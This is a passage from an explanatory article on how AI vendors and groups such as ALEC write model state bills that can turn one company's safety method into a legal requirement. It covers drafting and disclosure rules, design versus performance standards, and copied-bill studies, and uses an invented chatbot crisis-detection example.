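# Vendor-written AI bills that make one company's safety method a legal requirement

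## How an outside draft becomes law

A model bill is a template that someone outside a legislature writes for lawmakers to introduce, often in several states. Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* notes that advocacy groups, policy institutes and industry bodies all write them. Some AI templates come from vendors, which are companies that sell a product or service the bill would require, fund, certify, regulate or exempt. A vendor usually knows its technology better than anyone in the statehouse. It also gains if the law requires its own safety method, meaning its particular way of preventing or checking for harm, such as a detector, an audit or a written risk assessment.

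Most of this activity takes place in the American states. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, covers 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. State legislators introduced 1,564 of them and members of Congress introduced 240. Roughly 30 per cent focused on setting up task forces, so the number of bills overstates the amount of regulation. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported more state AI bills in 2026 than ever before.

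### From the policy office to the statute book

Staff in a vendor's policy office first write a template bill, and lobbyists take it to lawmakers who might sponsor it. Workday, a maker of human-resources software, sent its AI template to James Maroney, a Connecticut senator who convened a working group of legislators from many states, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The copy reporters obtained was marked "confidential". At this stage the legislature may hold no public document, and outsiders learn of the template only if someone shares it.

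The company then needs a legislator. In Montana, only legislators and committees may request a bill draft, according to the Montana Legislature's *Drafting Bills*. In West Virginia, an idea can't advance until one of the state's 134 legislators puts their name on it, according to Mountain State Spotlight (2023). From then on, the bill publicly carries the legislator's name. In California, a lobbyist can write an entire bill, shop it around the Capitol and have a member introduce it as the member's own work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019).

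The draft then goes to the legislature's own lawyers. Kate Meyer, writing for Colorado's drafting office, describes the process there (*How a Bill Becomes a…Bill! An Inside View of Drafting*). The legislator files a request, which can list outsiders the drafter may work with and existing legislation to use as a model. The drafter sometimes writes the text from scratch and sometimes starts from another state's law or from language supplied by interested parties. An editor checks readability and citations, then reads the draft aloud with a colleague to catch mistakes. A senior attorney reviews it for "workability" and for consistency with case law and the state and federal constitutions, and the drafter may accept or reject the comments.

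These are serious checks on a bill's legal quality, but Meyer's account includes no test of whether a safety method works or how many companies could supply it. House style also removes clues to a bill's origin, since a template edited to follow the state's drafting manual looks much like any other bill from that state.

In some places, drafters seem to rarely deal directly with outside authors. Aaron Allred, who oversees West Virginia's drafting office, told Mountain State Spotlight that lawmakers ask his staff to work directly with the lobbyists or constituents behind a bill in about 5 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often legislators hand over a lobbyist's text themselves. In California, KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* reported that the legislature's lawyers also draft unofficially for interest groups, at taxpayers'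 expense.

After a bill is introduced, a committee hears it, and the outside author often does much of the work of advocating for it. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* found such groups writing the talking points, leading the testimony and working to secure passage. They can also influence the bill through amendments. Colorado's "strike-below" amendment deletes everything under the enacting clause and substitutes new text, so the bill that passes may share only a number with the one the public first read.

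If both chambers pass the bill and the governor signs it, a state agency may still have to write rules on details such as which tests count, which documents a company must file, and who may certify a product. A vendor can offer wording at that stage too, and agency rules usually get less press attention than a floor vote.

### Where the origin goes on record

States differ widely in what they record about where a bill came from. Oregon has the clearest rule. A bill there must name any private organisation or person, other than a legislator, at whose formal request a member introduces it, and "formal request" includes giving a drafted measure to a member or committee. The chief sponsor must sign a statement that the list is complete, according to FindLaw's *Oregon Revised Statutes State Legislative Department and Laws § 171.127*. However, the rule applies to a bill's introduction, and its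 wording does not clearly cover a paragraph that a lobbyist supplies weeks later for an amendment.

In California, the outside group behind a bill is called the "sponsor" and the legislator is called the "author". Committee staff often list the sponsor in their analysis of a bill, but Rosenhall found in a review for the Sacramento Bee, *Interest groups often write legislation*, that no rule requires them to. Some sponsors went unlisted because staff did not flag them, and others because lawmakers rewrote the whole bill in the last days of the session. Rosenhall added that some members were reluctant to describe their bills as sponsored.

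Outside sponsorship is common even in this incomplete record. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used California's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40 per cent of the bills introduced and on more than 60 per cent of those that became law. For the 2013–14 session, KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* put the success rate at 67 per cent for sponsored bills and 43 per cent for bills overall. Part of the gap probably exists because lobbyists have little reason to spend a year on a hopeless bill. But Kroeger still found a link between sponsorship and passage after matching bills on a number of other characteristics.

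The best evidence of who wrote what is in the drafter's file, and access to it depends on the state. According to a Wisconsin Legislature checklist, the drafter keeps a file of all the background material that members submit. Colorado's statute, reproduced on FindLaw, treats the documents behind a bill request as work product and bars staff from revealing a bill's contents before it is introduced unless the requester consents. North Carolina keeps requests and drafts confidential until the legislator releases them, according to the General Assembly's *The Drafting Process*.

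Montana has gone back and forth on how much of its bill-drafting files the public can read. These "junque files" typically hold emails between legislators, staff and lobbyists, and may hold draft language that someone gave to the drafter, according to the Montana Legislature's *Limited Waiver of Legislative Privilege for Communications Related to Bill Drafts* (2024). The public had been able to read them for 30 years when, in September 2024, legislative staff began to black out material that might reveal a legislator's motives, in response to a court decision in another case. In January 2025 Judge John Kutzman ordered the complete files opened again, Montana Public Radio (2025) reported. The state appealed, and the Montana Supreme Court had not ruled by late October 2025, according to Coles's *Litigation Update for Saslav v. Howe (junque files)* (2025).

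Lobbying disclosure could fill some of these gaps. In 2017 an Oregon proposal would have made lobbyists publish their clients' position on every bill they tried to influence, as six other states then did. Dan Bates, a lobbyist with 18 clients, objected that positions change several times in a session, so the published record would often be wrong (Northwest News Network, *Oregon measure would require more disclosure from lobbyists*, 2017). That is a reasonable concern about recording positions, but it doesn't apply to recording which client wrote a bill, because authorship does not change from week to week.

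### Why lawmakers accept outside drafts

The simplest reason legislators use outside drafts is lack of time. The average legislative session lasts 8.5 months in California but just under two months in Arkansas and Florida, according to the Pew Research Center. The Oregon Health Authority's *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Report* calls Oregon's 2026 session a "five-week sprint". The average state legislature took in 3,036 bills in its 2021 session, according to State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*.

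State legislators also have few staff. State Innovation Exchange counted 7.9 staff for each legislator in full-time legislatures, 4.6 in hybrid ones and 1.7 in part-time ones. Members of part-time legislatures earned an average salary of $11,553 and need other work. A member of Congress has 36.7 staff. The state figures include everyone on the legislature's payroll, so fewer people are free to research AI policy for any one member. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff, a Colorado senator may pay aides for a total of 1,800 hours in the 2025–26 fiscal year, which is less than one full-time job. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that the number of legislative staff across the country peaked in 1996 and has declined since.

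Technical subjects make the shortage worse. Ken Cooley, a California assemblyman carrying a bill on the state's climate law, told KQED that he had not written the bill and was "certainly not an energy expert". A Workday lobbyist told Washington legislators that few of them ran for office thinking about AI as much as his company does. A ready-made draft saves a member weeks of work, and business-backed networks such as the American Legislative Exchange Council have long supplied such drafts. Kroeger found that California legislators used fewer group-written bills as they gained experience, as one would expect if the drafts make up for knowledge that new members lack.

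Lawmakers also want to match other states. Rich Olsen, who directs West Virginia's drafters, told Mountain State Spotlight that his office looks to other states for ideas about what a bill might be. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative who worked with several technology companies on his AI bill, told The Record that legislatures should collaborate so that companies do not face conflicting rules. That aim is reasonable, but it gives the first state's text unusual weight and makes the text's origin even harder to trace. A legislator who copies Connecticut's bill may not know that Connecticut's senator had a company's template.

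### Who else writes model bills

Unions and nonprofits also draft and promote AI bills. CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide for activists in the Communications Workers of America union, points to a menu of model bills from a committee affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. It also lists templates in preparation at the UC Berkeley Labor Center and at Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an AI safety nonprofit, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Pham and colleagues compared the wording of bills by computer and found that a federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, was very similar to a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

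A union wants rules that favour its members, and a safety group wants rules that reflect its view of the danger. Legislators can weigh those interests in the open, so outside authorship alone is not evidence against a bill. A vendor differs from these groups because it may sell the thing that the bill makes compulsory. To tell whether it does, one has to look at how the bill describes the duty.

### Prescribing the means or the result

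A town's contract for a water treatment plant can specify the type of pump, exactly where it must stand and how it connects to the other equipment. Or the contract can specify a result, such as a quantity of clean water per hour, and let the builder choose the pump. *Beware the Performance Specification*, from the law firm Cohen Seglias, uses the pump to illustrate the first kind of contract. In legislation, a rule that prescribes the means is a design mandate, and a rule that prescribes only the result is a performance standard.

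Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, describe performance standards as the generally accepted best practice but observe that agencies often default to design standards. According to a summary from the Mercatus Center, the market-oriented research centre that published the paper, the main objections to design standards are that they impose one compliance technology on every business and often discourage or even outlaw a better one. The summary adds that a well-made performance standard can reduce favouritism. OMB, the White House budget office, also lists performance criteria as preferable to design criteria "when appropriate".

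A performance standard works only if someone can measure the result, which is a serious problem for AI. Anyone can test tap water, but it is much harder to show that a school's weapons detector would have stopped a shooting, or that an AI developer has made a catastrophe less likely, because these events are rare and a year without one proves little. Legislators who cannot measure the result tend to prescribe the means instead, and then they need someone to tell them which means to choose.

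Three other legal devices can give a private method public force:

- **Incorporation by reference** gives a privately written standard legal force by citing it in a law or regulation. OMB's Circular A-119 encourages federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies in procurement and regulation, so as to benefit from private expertise. The legislature or agency adopts the text, but a private body wrote it.
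- **A safe harbour** protects a firm from liability if it follows a stated practice. The firm remains free to do something else, but it then gives up the protection, so a safe harbour for one method can work almost like a mandate.
- **Preemption** is the displacement of state law by federal law. A single federal text can replace many state ones, which raises the value of having written it. President Trump's executive order of late 2025 did not wait for such a text: it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as IAPP noted.

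A vendor's engineer can improve a bill by warning the committee that a certain kind of detector fails in poor light. But if the same engineer supplies the bill's definition of "detector", and only the engineer's employer makes a product that fits it, the committee has given that company the market. Most real drafts fall somewhere between these cases and raise the question of when useful expertise becomes a legal advantage for one company's method.

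## What it means to write one company's safety method into law

Expertise turns into a legal advantage for one company's method when four conditions hold at once:

- Origin: a vendor wrote the text, or the part of it that matters.
- Gain: the vendor earns money or escapes a cost if the bill passes.
- Wording: the text favours the vendor's method over rival methods.
- Evidence: nobody independent of the vendor has shown that the method works.

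An independent tester sells neither the method nor a competing one, and tests the method on cases the vendor did not choose. A sales demonstration doesn't count as an independent test, because the vendor decides what the audience sees.

### Each condition without the others

Suppose a chatbot company drafts a bill that makes every chatbot operator, including itself, help pay for a crisis line that outside researchers have found effective. This bill meets only the origin condition, because the company wrote the text but gains nothing from it, and its rivals face the same duty.

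Companies can also gain from a safety rule they didn't write. If a city's own staff write a rule requiring smoke alarms in rented flats, every alarm maker sells more, but any working alarm satisfies the rule, and fire researchers have tested alarms for decades.

A senator's bill might require doctors to use a depression questionnaire that a university gives away free. People who wrote other questionnaires would lose out, but no company sells the chosen one, and independent studies support it. A legislature might also require chatbots to remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine, before anyone has tested whether reminders help. That rule would give no company an advantage, because any programmer can write a reminder.

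Of these conditions, the wording and the lack of evidence cause most of the harm, because together they commit the public to an unproven method and shut out alternatives. Who wrote the law doesn't change its effects. A school that must buy an untested detector is no better off if a legislator wrote the rule instead of the vendor. But knowing that a vendor wrote it gives people a reason to check the wording and evidence.

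Gain is the weakest of the four signs. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

### One clause, seven wordings

Wording can favour a method openly or almost invisibly, and an invented example makes the differences easier to see. A real California law, SB 243 of 2025, requires chatbot platforms to have protocols for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). Imagine another state whose bill reads: "The operator of a chatbot shall use ____ to identify users at risk of suicide and show them a crisis line." Five imaginary companies want to supply whatever goes in the blank:

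- Alder, which drafted the bill, scores each message for signs of danger. It has a patent on its scoring formula, a federal certificate and customers in 20 states.
- Birch also scores each message, with a formula of its own.
- Cedar scores the conversation as a whole, on the theory that people reveal danger gradually.
- Dogwood uses software to pick out worrying conversations and passes them to trained counsellors.
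- Elm retrains the operator's chatbot to notice a crisis itself, so it produces no scores.

| What fills the blank | Who could supply it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| "AlderGuard" | Alder | 1 |
| "a patented system that scores every message and already operates in 20 states" | Alder | 1 |
| "a system that holds the federal crisis-technology certificate" | Alder, and later any rival that obtains the certificate | 1 at first |
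| "a system that conforms to Standard 12", which requires Alder's patented formula | Alder, and Birch if Alder sells it a licence | 1 or 2 |
| "a system that scores every message and stores the scores for a year" | Alder at once, Birch after it adds storage | 1, then 2 |
| "a system that an outside auditor reviews each year, unless the supplier sells it as part of a customer-service package" | All five, but Alder sells such a package and skips the audit | 5 |
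| "any system that, in the state's test, finds at least 90 per cent of users at risk and wrongly flags at most 2 per cent of the others" | Whoever passes: suppose Birch, Cedar and Dogwood do | 3 |

Naming a product in a bill is the crudest way to favour it and the easiest to spot, but legislators can remove the name without changing the result. Lieb and Hanna (2024), in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, reported that a Kansas representative first proposed naming ZeroEyes, a company that sells AI gun detection, in a school funding measure. The final version dropped the name but kept criteria that only ZeroEyes met, so a search for company names would not find it. Requirements that name no company but that only one company can meet are a single-supplier specification.

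A credential looks more neutral because a public body awards it and rivals can apply, but applications take time, and Alder may sign up most of the state's operators before Birch gets its certificate. The credential may also certify something other than what the bill needs. ZeroEyes advertised itself in 2024 as the only AI gun detector with a particular federal anti-terrorism designation, according to Campus Security Today's *ZeroEyes, Stonemont Security Applaud Iowa, Kansas and Missouri State Legislatures* (2024). That designation comes from a 2002 law that gives companies liability protection. An Iowa legislator objected in debate that it was meant to encourage companies to develop technology, not to give one company an edge.

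With the patented standard, Alder decides how many competitors it will have. Lawyers call a patent like this standard-essential, because anyone who complies with the standard must use it. If Alder licenses the patent to Birch, the market has two sellers, which looks like competition, but Birch may owe Alder a fee on every sale. Cedar, Dogwood and Elm would have to give up their own methods to take part.

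A legal duty that matches what one firm already does gives that firm an advantage, which grows with how much its competitors have to change. Birch needs only some extra storage, but Cedar would need a new product. In AI policy, the advantage is sometimes small. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its own safety policy and has supported laws that require similar transparency from other developers. Writing and publishing a policy costs a large developer much less than rebuilding a product, though following the policy may cost more.

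The scope exemption is the hardest wording to catch because all five suppliers can comply, so counting them reveals no problem. Alder's advantage is that only its rivals pay for the yearly audit. Real drafts also use scope limits. The Record reported that Workday's template covered only tools that someone built, adapted or marketed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that five of six similar chatbot bills exempted chatbots housed within another service, and Google publicly supported three of those five. Counting suppliers shows only which ones are shut out, so someone also has to compare what compliance costs each company.

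### What the performance standard does and doesn't fix

The last wording in the table is a performance standard. In the invented test, Alder fails because it finds only 80 per cent of the users at risk, and Elm fails because it raises too many false alarms. The first five wordings would therefore have required or favoured a system that fails the test. If Alder alone had passed, only one system would again comply, but Alder would have won its market by passing the test rather than by drafting the bill.

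The standard needs both of its numbers, because a system that flags every user finds 100 per cent of those at risk. Even with both, most flags can be wrong. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at risk. Among 100,000 users, a system that only just passes would find 90 of the 100 at risk and wrongly flag 1,998 others, or about 22 false alarms for each person it finds. That may be acceptable when the response is a phone number on a screen, but it would be much harder to defend if the response were a visit from the police.

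A vendor can also bias a performance standard toward its own product by helping to write the test. If the state tests systems on single messages, Cedar loses the benefit of reading whole conversations, and Alder and Birch look better than they would in real use. This would happen even though the clause still covers "any system". Whoever supplies the test cases and decides which users in them were at risk has much of the influence that the drafter of a specification would have.

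### Hard cases

Some bills meet part of the definition, and they show where its edges are.

If independent testers find that only Alder's system works, the evidence condition is not met, and a law that leads every operator to Alder is not an example of the practice. The legislature would still do better to require the result than to name Alder. Alder would get the whole market either way, but a performance standard lets operators switch when someone builds a better system, and the prospect of a rival may keep Alder's prices down.

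Anthropic (2026) published recommended provisions that would require each large AI developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework and to hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic sells products that the provisions would regulate, and it probably gains something from a duty it already largely meets. On evidence, the document describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as "young". But the provisions mostly let each developer choose its own tests and safeguards, so they do not meet the definition's condition that a law require one company's method. A rule that looks open to different methods is open in practice if a competitor with a different approach to safety would have to change very little to comply.

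Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, wants states to set up voluntary testing by outside panels, with some legal immunity for companies that meet the standards, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it takes no corporate donations, and nothing suggests that a vendor wrote its draft. But if the idea becomes law, it will create a market for the testing.

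The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances that can form around such rules, in which businesses that profit from a rule join groups that support it on principle. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that these alliances need not be cynical. For the definition, the important question is who may act as a tester. If a bill allows many kinds of tester, no method gains much. But if only one organisation could qualify, and nobody had shown that its tests work, the bill would deserve the same suspicion as Alder's, even though no vendor wrote any of it.

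A bill that requires only what all the large AI firms already do doesn't write one company's method into law. Its wording favours none of those firms over the others, though it may favour all of them over newcomers. State bills that "mirror industrial practice" have become law while the most demanding ones have failed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of rules for the most advanced AI.

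The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and he presumed this was because the cost of compliance kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that he drew this conclusion too quickly. The rule might have stayed in place through inertia, because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public liked it. Large AI developers may likewise accept a rule without complaint for reasons other than keeping competitors out. This does not settle whether the required safety practice works, though, and its use by every firm is poor evidence that it prevents harm.

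### Lobbying, capture and procurement favouritism

Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) models lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators, whereas older theories treat it as a way to buy votes or change minds. A finished draft bill is a large grant of this kind. The theory is about the help a legislator receives, but three of the four conditions concern what the bill's text does and whether its method works. For example, a software company that writes a tax cut for itself is lobbying without making its safety method compulsory for anyone.

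Regulatory capture is a broader charge and harder to prove. Carpenter and Moss define it as regulation that an industry, through its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" turns away from the public interest and towards itself. They require three kinds of proof: an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. A single statute is not a repeated pattern, and its beneficiary may be one company rather than an industry, as with Alder, which gains at the expense of four competitors. Meeting the four conditions also doesn't establish that the public lost anything, because a method without evidence may still work. If Alder's system does some good but less than a rival's would have done, the result resembles what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in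 which special interests reduce the benefit of a rule but the public is still better off than with no rule.

Research on AI uses the word "capture" for many other things. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms, including shaping public debate and stretching the meaning of copyright law. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

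The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly about missing rules, weak rules and rules that stress some policy goals too heavily. Capture can also produce strict laws, because a vendor may want tough rules that increase demand for its product. Alder would be happy with a strict duty, frequent inspections and heavy fines, provided that its own system is the way to avoid the fines.

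Writing one company's safety method into law most closely resembles procurement favouritism, in which an official slants a public purchase towards one bidder, usually through the specification. Favouritism of that kind usually affects a single contract, which is paid for with public money and eventually ends. A statute stays in force until the legislature changes it or it expires, and it can make private companies buy the favoured product with their own money.

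Legislation and procurement overlap when legislators attach a specification to a grant. In 2024 Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas kept $5 million for school safety grants but struck out the gun-detection criteria, which she said would have turned the programme "into a no-bid contract" (Insurance Journal, 2024). A company that loses a slanted tender can often challenge the award, but Omnilert, a competitor that could not meet the Kansas criteria, had no award to challenge. Its head of marketing instead contacted the governor's office, hoping for a veto.

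## How interest groups have copied bills from state to state

The Kansas criteria would have shaped how one state spent its school safety grants, but legislators in dozens of states can introduce the same template bill within a few years. Much of the research on this copying concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings mostly conservative state legislators together with companies to write model bills.

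### How ALEC works

Conservative activists founded ALEC in 1973. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) put its membership at about 2,000 state legislators, mostly Republicans, along with several hundred companies and a number of think tanks and foundations. Legislators then paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000 and could spend up to $50,000 more to sponsor an event. ALEC's guide to AI legislation, *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), still puts the number of legislators at more than 2,000.

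ALEC's legislators and company representatives sit together on task forces, each covering an area such as criminal justice or technology, where they discuss drafts and vote on them. A draft that passes goes to ALEC's board of directors, which consists of state legislators. If the board approves it, ALEC publishes the text and promotes it at events, and any member legislator can introduce it in their own state. ALEC also supplies research and expert witnesses. In the early 1990s it reported answering 100 to 200 research requests from legislators each month. Tommy Thompson, who later became governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings, disguising them a little and declaring them his own.

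The main dispute is over how much control companies have within ALEC. The New York Times, which Hertel-Fernandez quotes, reported from meeting minutes that company members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators wanted. Under the bylaws of the time, ALEC could remove a legislator from a task force's leadership for any reason, but could remove a company's representative only for a cause such as unpaid dues. ALEC's senior director of policy acknowledged that companies, lawyers and other outside sources wrote most of the bills.

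ALEC replies that legislators always have the final say over what it adopts. This can be true even if companies can block drafts. The board of legislators decides which drafts become ALEC policy, but drafts that companies have stopped in a task force never reach the board.

### Bills introduced and bills enacted

In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of bills copied from every kind of interest group. The two newspapers used a computer program to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states. They found that over eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those became law. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. The Center separately found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases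 and traced the wording to its source in dozens of cases.

The figure of 10,000 is a minimum. The newspapers' program found nearly verbatim copies of model bills but missed bills that expressed the same ideas in different words. It could also only compare bills against the model bills the reporters had, so it missed copies of any others.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used a narrower set of templates but counted more kinds of matches. They collected nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group and trained a classifier to find bills that shared the proposals' wording or underlying concepts. The table compares their count with the newspapers' and with one that ALEC published about itself.

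| Who counted | Period | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC, its own models | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, one business group's models | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| USA Today and the Arizona Republic, models from many groups | Eight years to 2018 | At least 10,000 | More than 2,100 | About 21% |

In all three counts, most copied bills failed. The counts don't show whether copying helps a bill pass, because none of them compares copied bills with similar bills that legislators wrote themselves.

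The number of bills introduced can also be a misleading measure of a group's power in a state. In 1995 California legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills, more than in any other state except Illinois, but California ranked near the bottom in the number it enacted. Virginia enacted the most, with 21.

A legislator who sponsors a copied bill may not know who wrote it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, learned from the reporters that he had sponsored or co-sponsored 72 copied bills, 13 of which became law. He was the main sponsor of only one. Pennsylvania members recruit co-sponsors with short memos that do not include the bill's text or name its author. The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors across the country. Half knew that they had sponsored a model bill, while 20 did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the text. Five insisted that the bill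 was their own work, although several passages matched a model almost word for word.

### Which legislators use the templates

Hertel-Fernandez asked why some states enact far more ALEC bills than others. He started from Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbyists give legislators free labour, and reasoned that legislators with little time and few staff would value a finished bill most. To test this, he combined an internal ALEC list of 231 enactments in 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. The survey asked how much time they spent on policy work, such as studying bills, and on other work, such as campaigning and helping constituents.

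His statistical model predicted that the legislature spending the least time on policy would enact 14 ALEC bills and the one spending the most would enact about two. The median state enacted three. Ideology also mattered, and it changed the effect of resources. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures was 11 bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal state, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

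A second test covered 1,236 legislators in ten states. The predicted share of bills taken from ALEC was 17 per cent for members with no committee leadership posts and 7 per cent for members with three or more, who usually have better access to committee staff. Among the most conservative members, the predicted shares were 35 per cent and 10 per cent.

These are correlations from a single year, and ALEC compiled the list of enactments itself, though Hertel-Fernandez checked it in ten states and matched nearly all the listed models to real laws. The bigger limit is that his theory explains the use of ALEC's text better than it explains outside drafting in general. Kroeger found that outside groups sponsor many bills in California, which has a full-time legislature with plenty of staff. The political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures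 because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. Thinly staffed legislatures may be the most likely to use a national template, while interest groups may find it worthwhile to draft bills specifically for a large state like California.

### ALEC's AI templates

ALEC adopted a resolution in August 2023 that favoured free-market solutions for AI, and that year it also approved two templates against sexual deepfakes. A broader bill, the *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, followed in 2024. The act would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under the state's attorney general. The office would review the state's existing AI rules, identify gaps and barriers, and run a "learning laboratory" for companies that want to test AI products. Participating companies could apply for "regulatory mitigation", such as reduced fines or time to fix a violation before any penalty.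 A mitigation agreement could last 12 months and be extended once for another 12. The act would expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it.

The template names no product and requires no particular safety method. It also provides for state agencies to report which vendor supplied each AI system they use and whether an independent third party has tested it. Legislators would want this information before making a vendor's method compulsory. The template would benefit industry more generally. The office would look for rules that hold back AI and evaluate current and proposed rules "in cooperation with artificial intelligence developers", so companies would help assess the rules that apply to them.

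ALEC says a Utah law, SB 149 of 2024, inspired the act. The Right to Compute Act also began as a state law, which Montana enacted in 2025. It requires a government that restricts the lawful use of computing to show that the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. ALEC adopted its own version on 11 August 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. That version is "essentially identical" to Montana's, according to the R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. Matching text in a third state is therefore not enough to identify ALEC as the original author without checking the dates.

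Companies voted on at least some of the AI templates. In July 2025 ALEC's public and private sector members both voted to adopt a bill against special taxes on AI, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025). The Alliance, an outside advocacy group, had written the bill.

ALEC's approval does not guarantee that a bill will pass. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action urged legislators to make New Hampshire the second state with a right-to-compute law. They sent the bill to further study instead, and it did not become law in 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Most AI bills fail, regardless of who writes them. Morabito counts well over 1,000 introduced in 2025, of which about 118 became law.

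At its 2026 annual meeting, ALEC approved 74 model policies on all subjects, including one on AI in mental health. That policy combines a transparency requirement and a liability standard with a voluntary safe harbour for companies that follow responsible development practices. This is closer to text that could favour one firm's method, because a company whose existing practices count as "responsible" gets the protection without changing them.

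### The legislators' own network

Legislators have also formed their own network. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut told reporters in May 2023 that he planned to bring together colleagues from other states on AI. His Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group grew from more than 60 lawmakers to over 200, from at least 45 states, by October 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney chaired its bipartisan steering committee. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank, organised the meetings. Outside experts could take part except in closed sessions, which were for lawmakers and their staff.

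In late 2024, 62 legislators signed an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, which promised draft models for the coming sessions. They added that a model written by some members did not imply the endorsement of the others. The resulting bills generally required developers to share information about their systems and businesses using those systems to complete impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's risks that a company may carry out itself. By contrast, ALEC's toolkit criticises mandatory audits and risk assessments, and its template on discrimination simply confirms that existing law applies when someone uses AI to discriminate.

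Free-market groups feared that the paperwork required by the working group's bills would keep new companies out. Consumer groups objected to an exemption for decisions with "sufficient human review", because a single employee approving whatever the software recommended might satisfy it. The R Street Institute, which also criticized the bills, reports in *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* that Workday, whose own template had gone to Maroney, endorsed the working group's efforts.

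Much of the criticism fell on the Future of Privacy Forum. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied that lawmakers set the group's agenda and that the Forum was a neutral facilitator. He also wrote that more than 90 per cent of the Forum's funding came from the private sector. He denied any role in the Texas AI bill, whose author, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, sat on the group's steering committee but had worked on the text with a conservative think tank. On 25 February 2025 the Forum withdrew from the group to protect its reputation for neutrality. Because the organiser was industry-funded and the meetings were closed, outsiders could not easily rule out that a company had chosen the group's wording, though the funding doesn't show that one did.

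The effort then lost momentum. Virginia's governor vetoed the state's bill, and in March Capriglione replaced his with a much weaker version. But in May 2025, members of the group prepared a letter opposing a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

That September, Princeton University opened another venue for state legislators. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, describes it as a neutral place to learn about AI, with invitation-only sessions. Participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone. This should encourage frank discussion, but it also prevents outsiders from learning who first suggested an idea that later appears in a bill.

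### Templates from unions and consumer groups

Unions, civil rights groups and consumer groups also have template AI bills, but they lack a network like ALEC's. In 2012 a University of Wisconsin professor founded ALICE, a library of bills for state legislators. When Hertel-Fernandez wrote about it in 2014, it had no legislators as official members and far less money than ALEC. He later told the 2019 investigators that progressive groups had not invested enough in relationships. ALEC approaches legislators when they first win office and meets them every year after that, so new members know whom to call. The Communications Workers of America recommends a menu of union bills to its activists, but relies on them to find sponsors.

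A template can get sponsors without such a network. Pham and colleagues, for example, matched a Lawyers' Committee template to a federal bill. Liberal groups have also gotten copied bills introduced in the states. The only model bill that Murt sponsored himself was a workplace smoking ban from the progressive State Innovation Exchange.

### How a single vendor differs from a network

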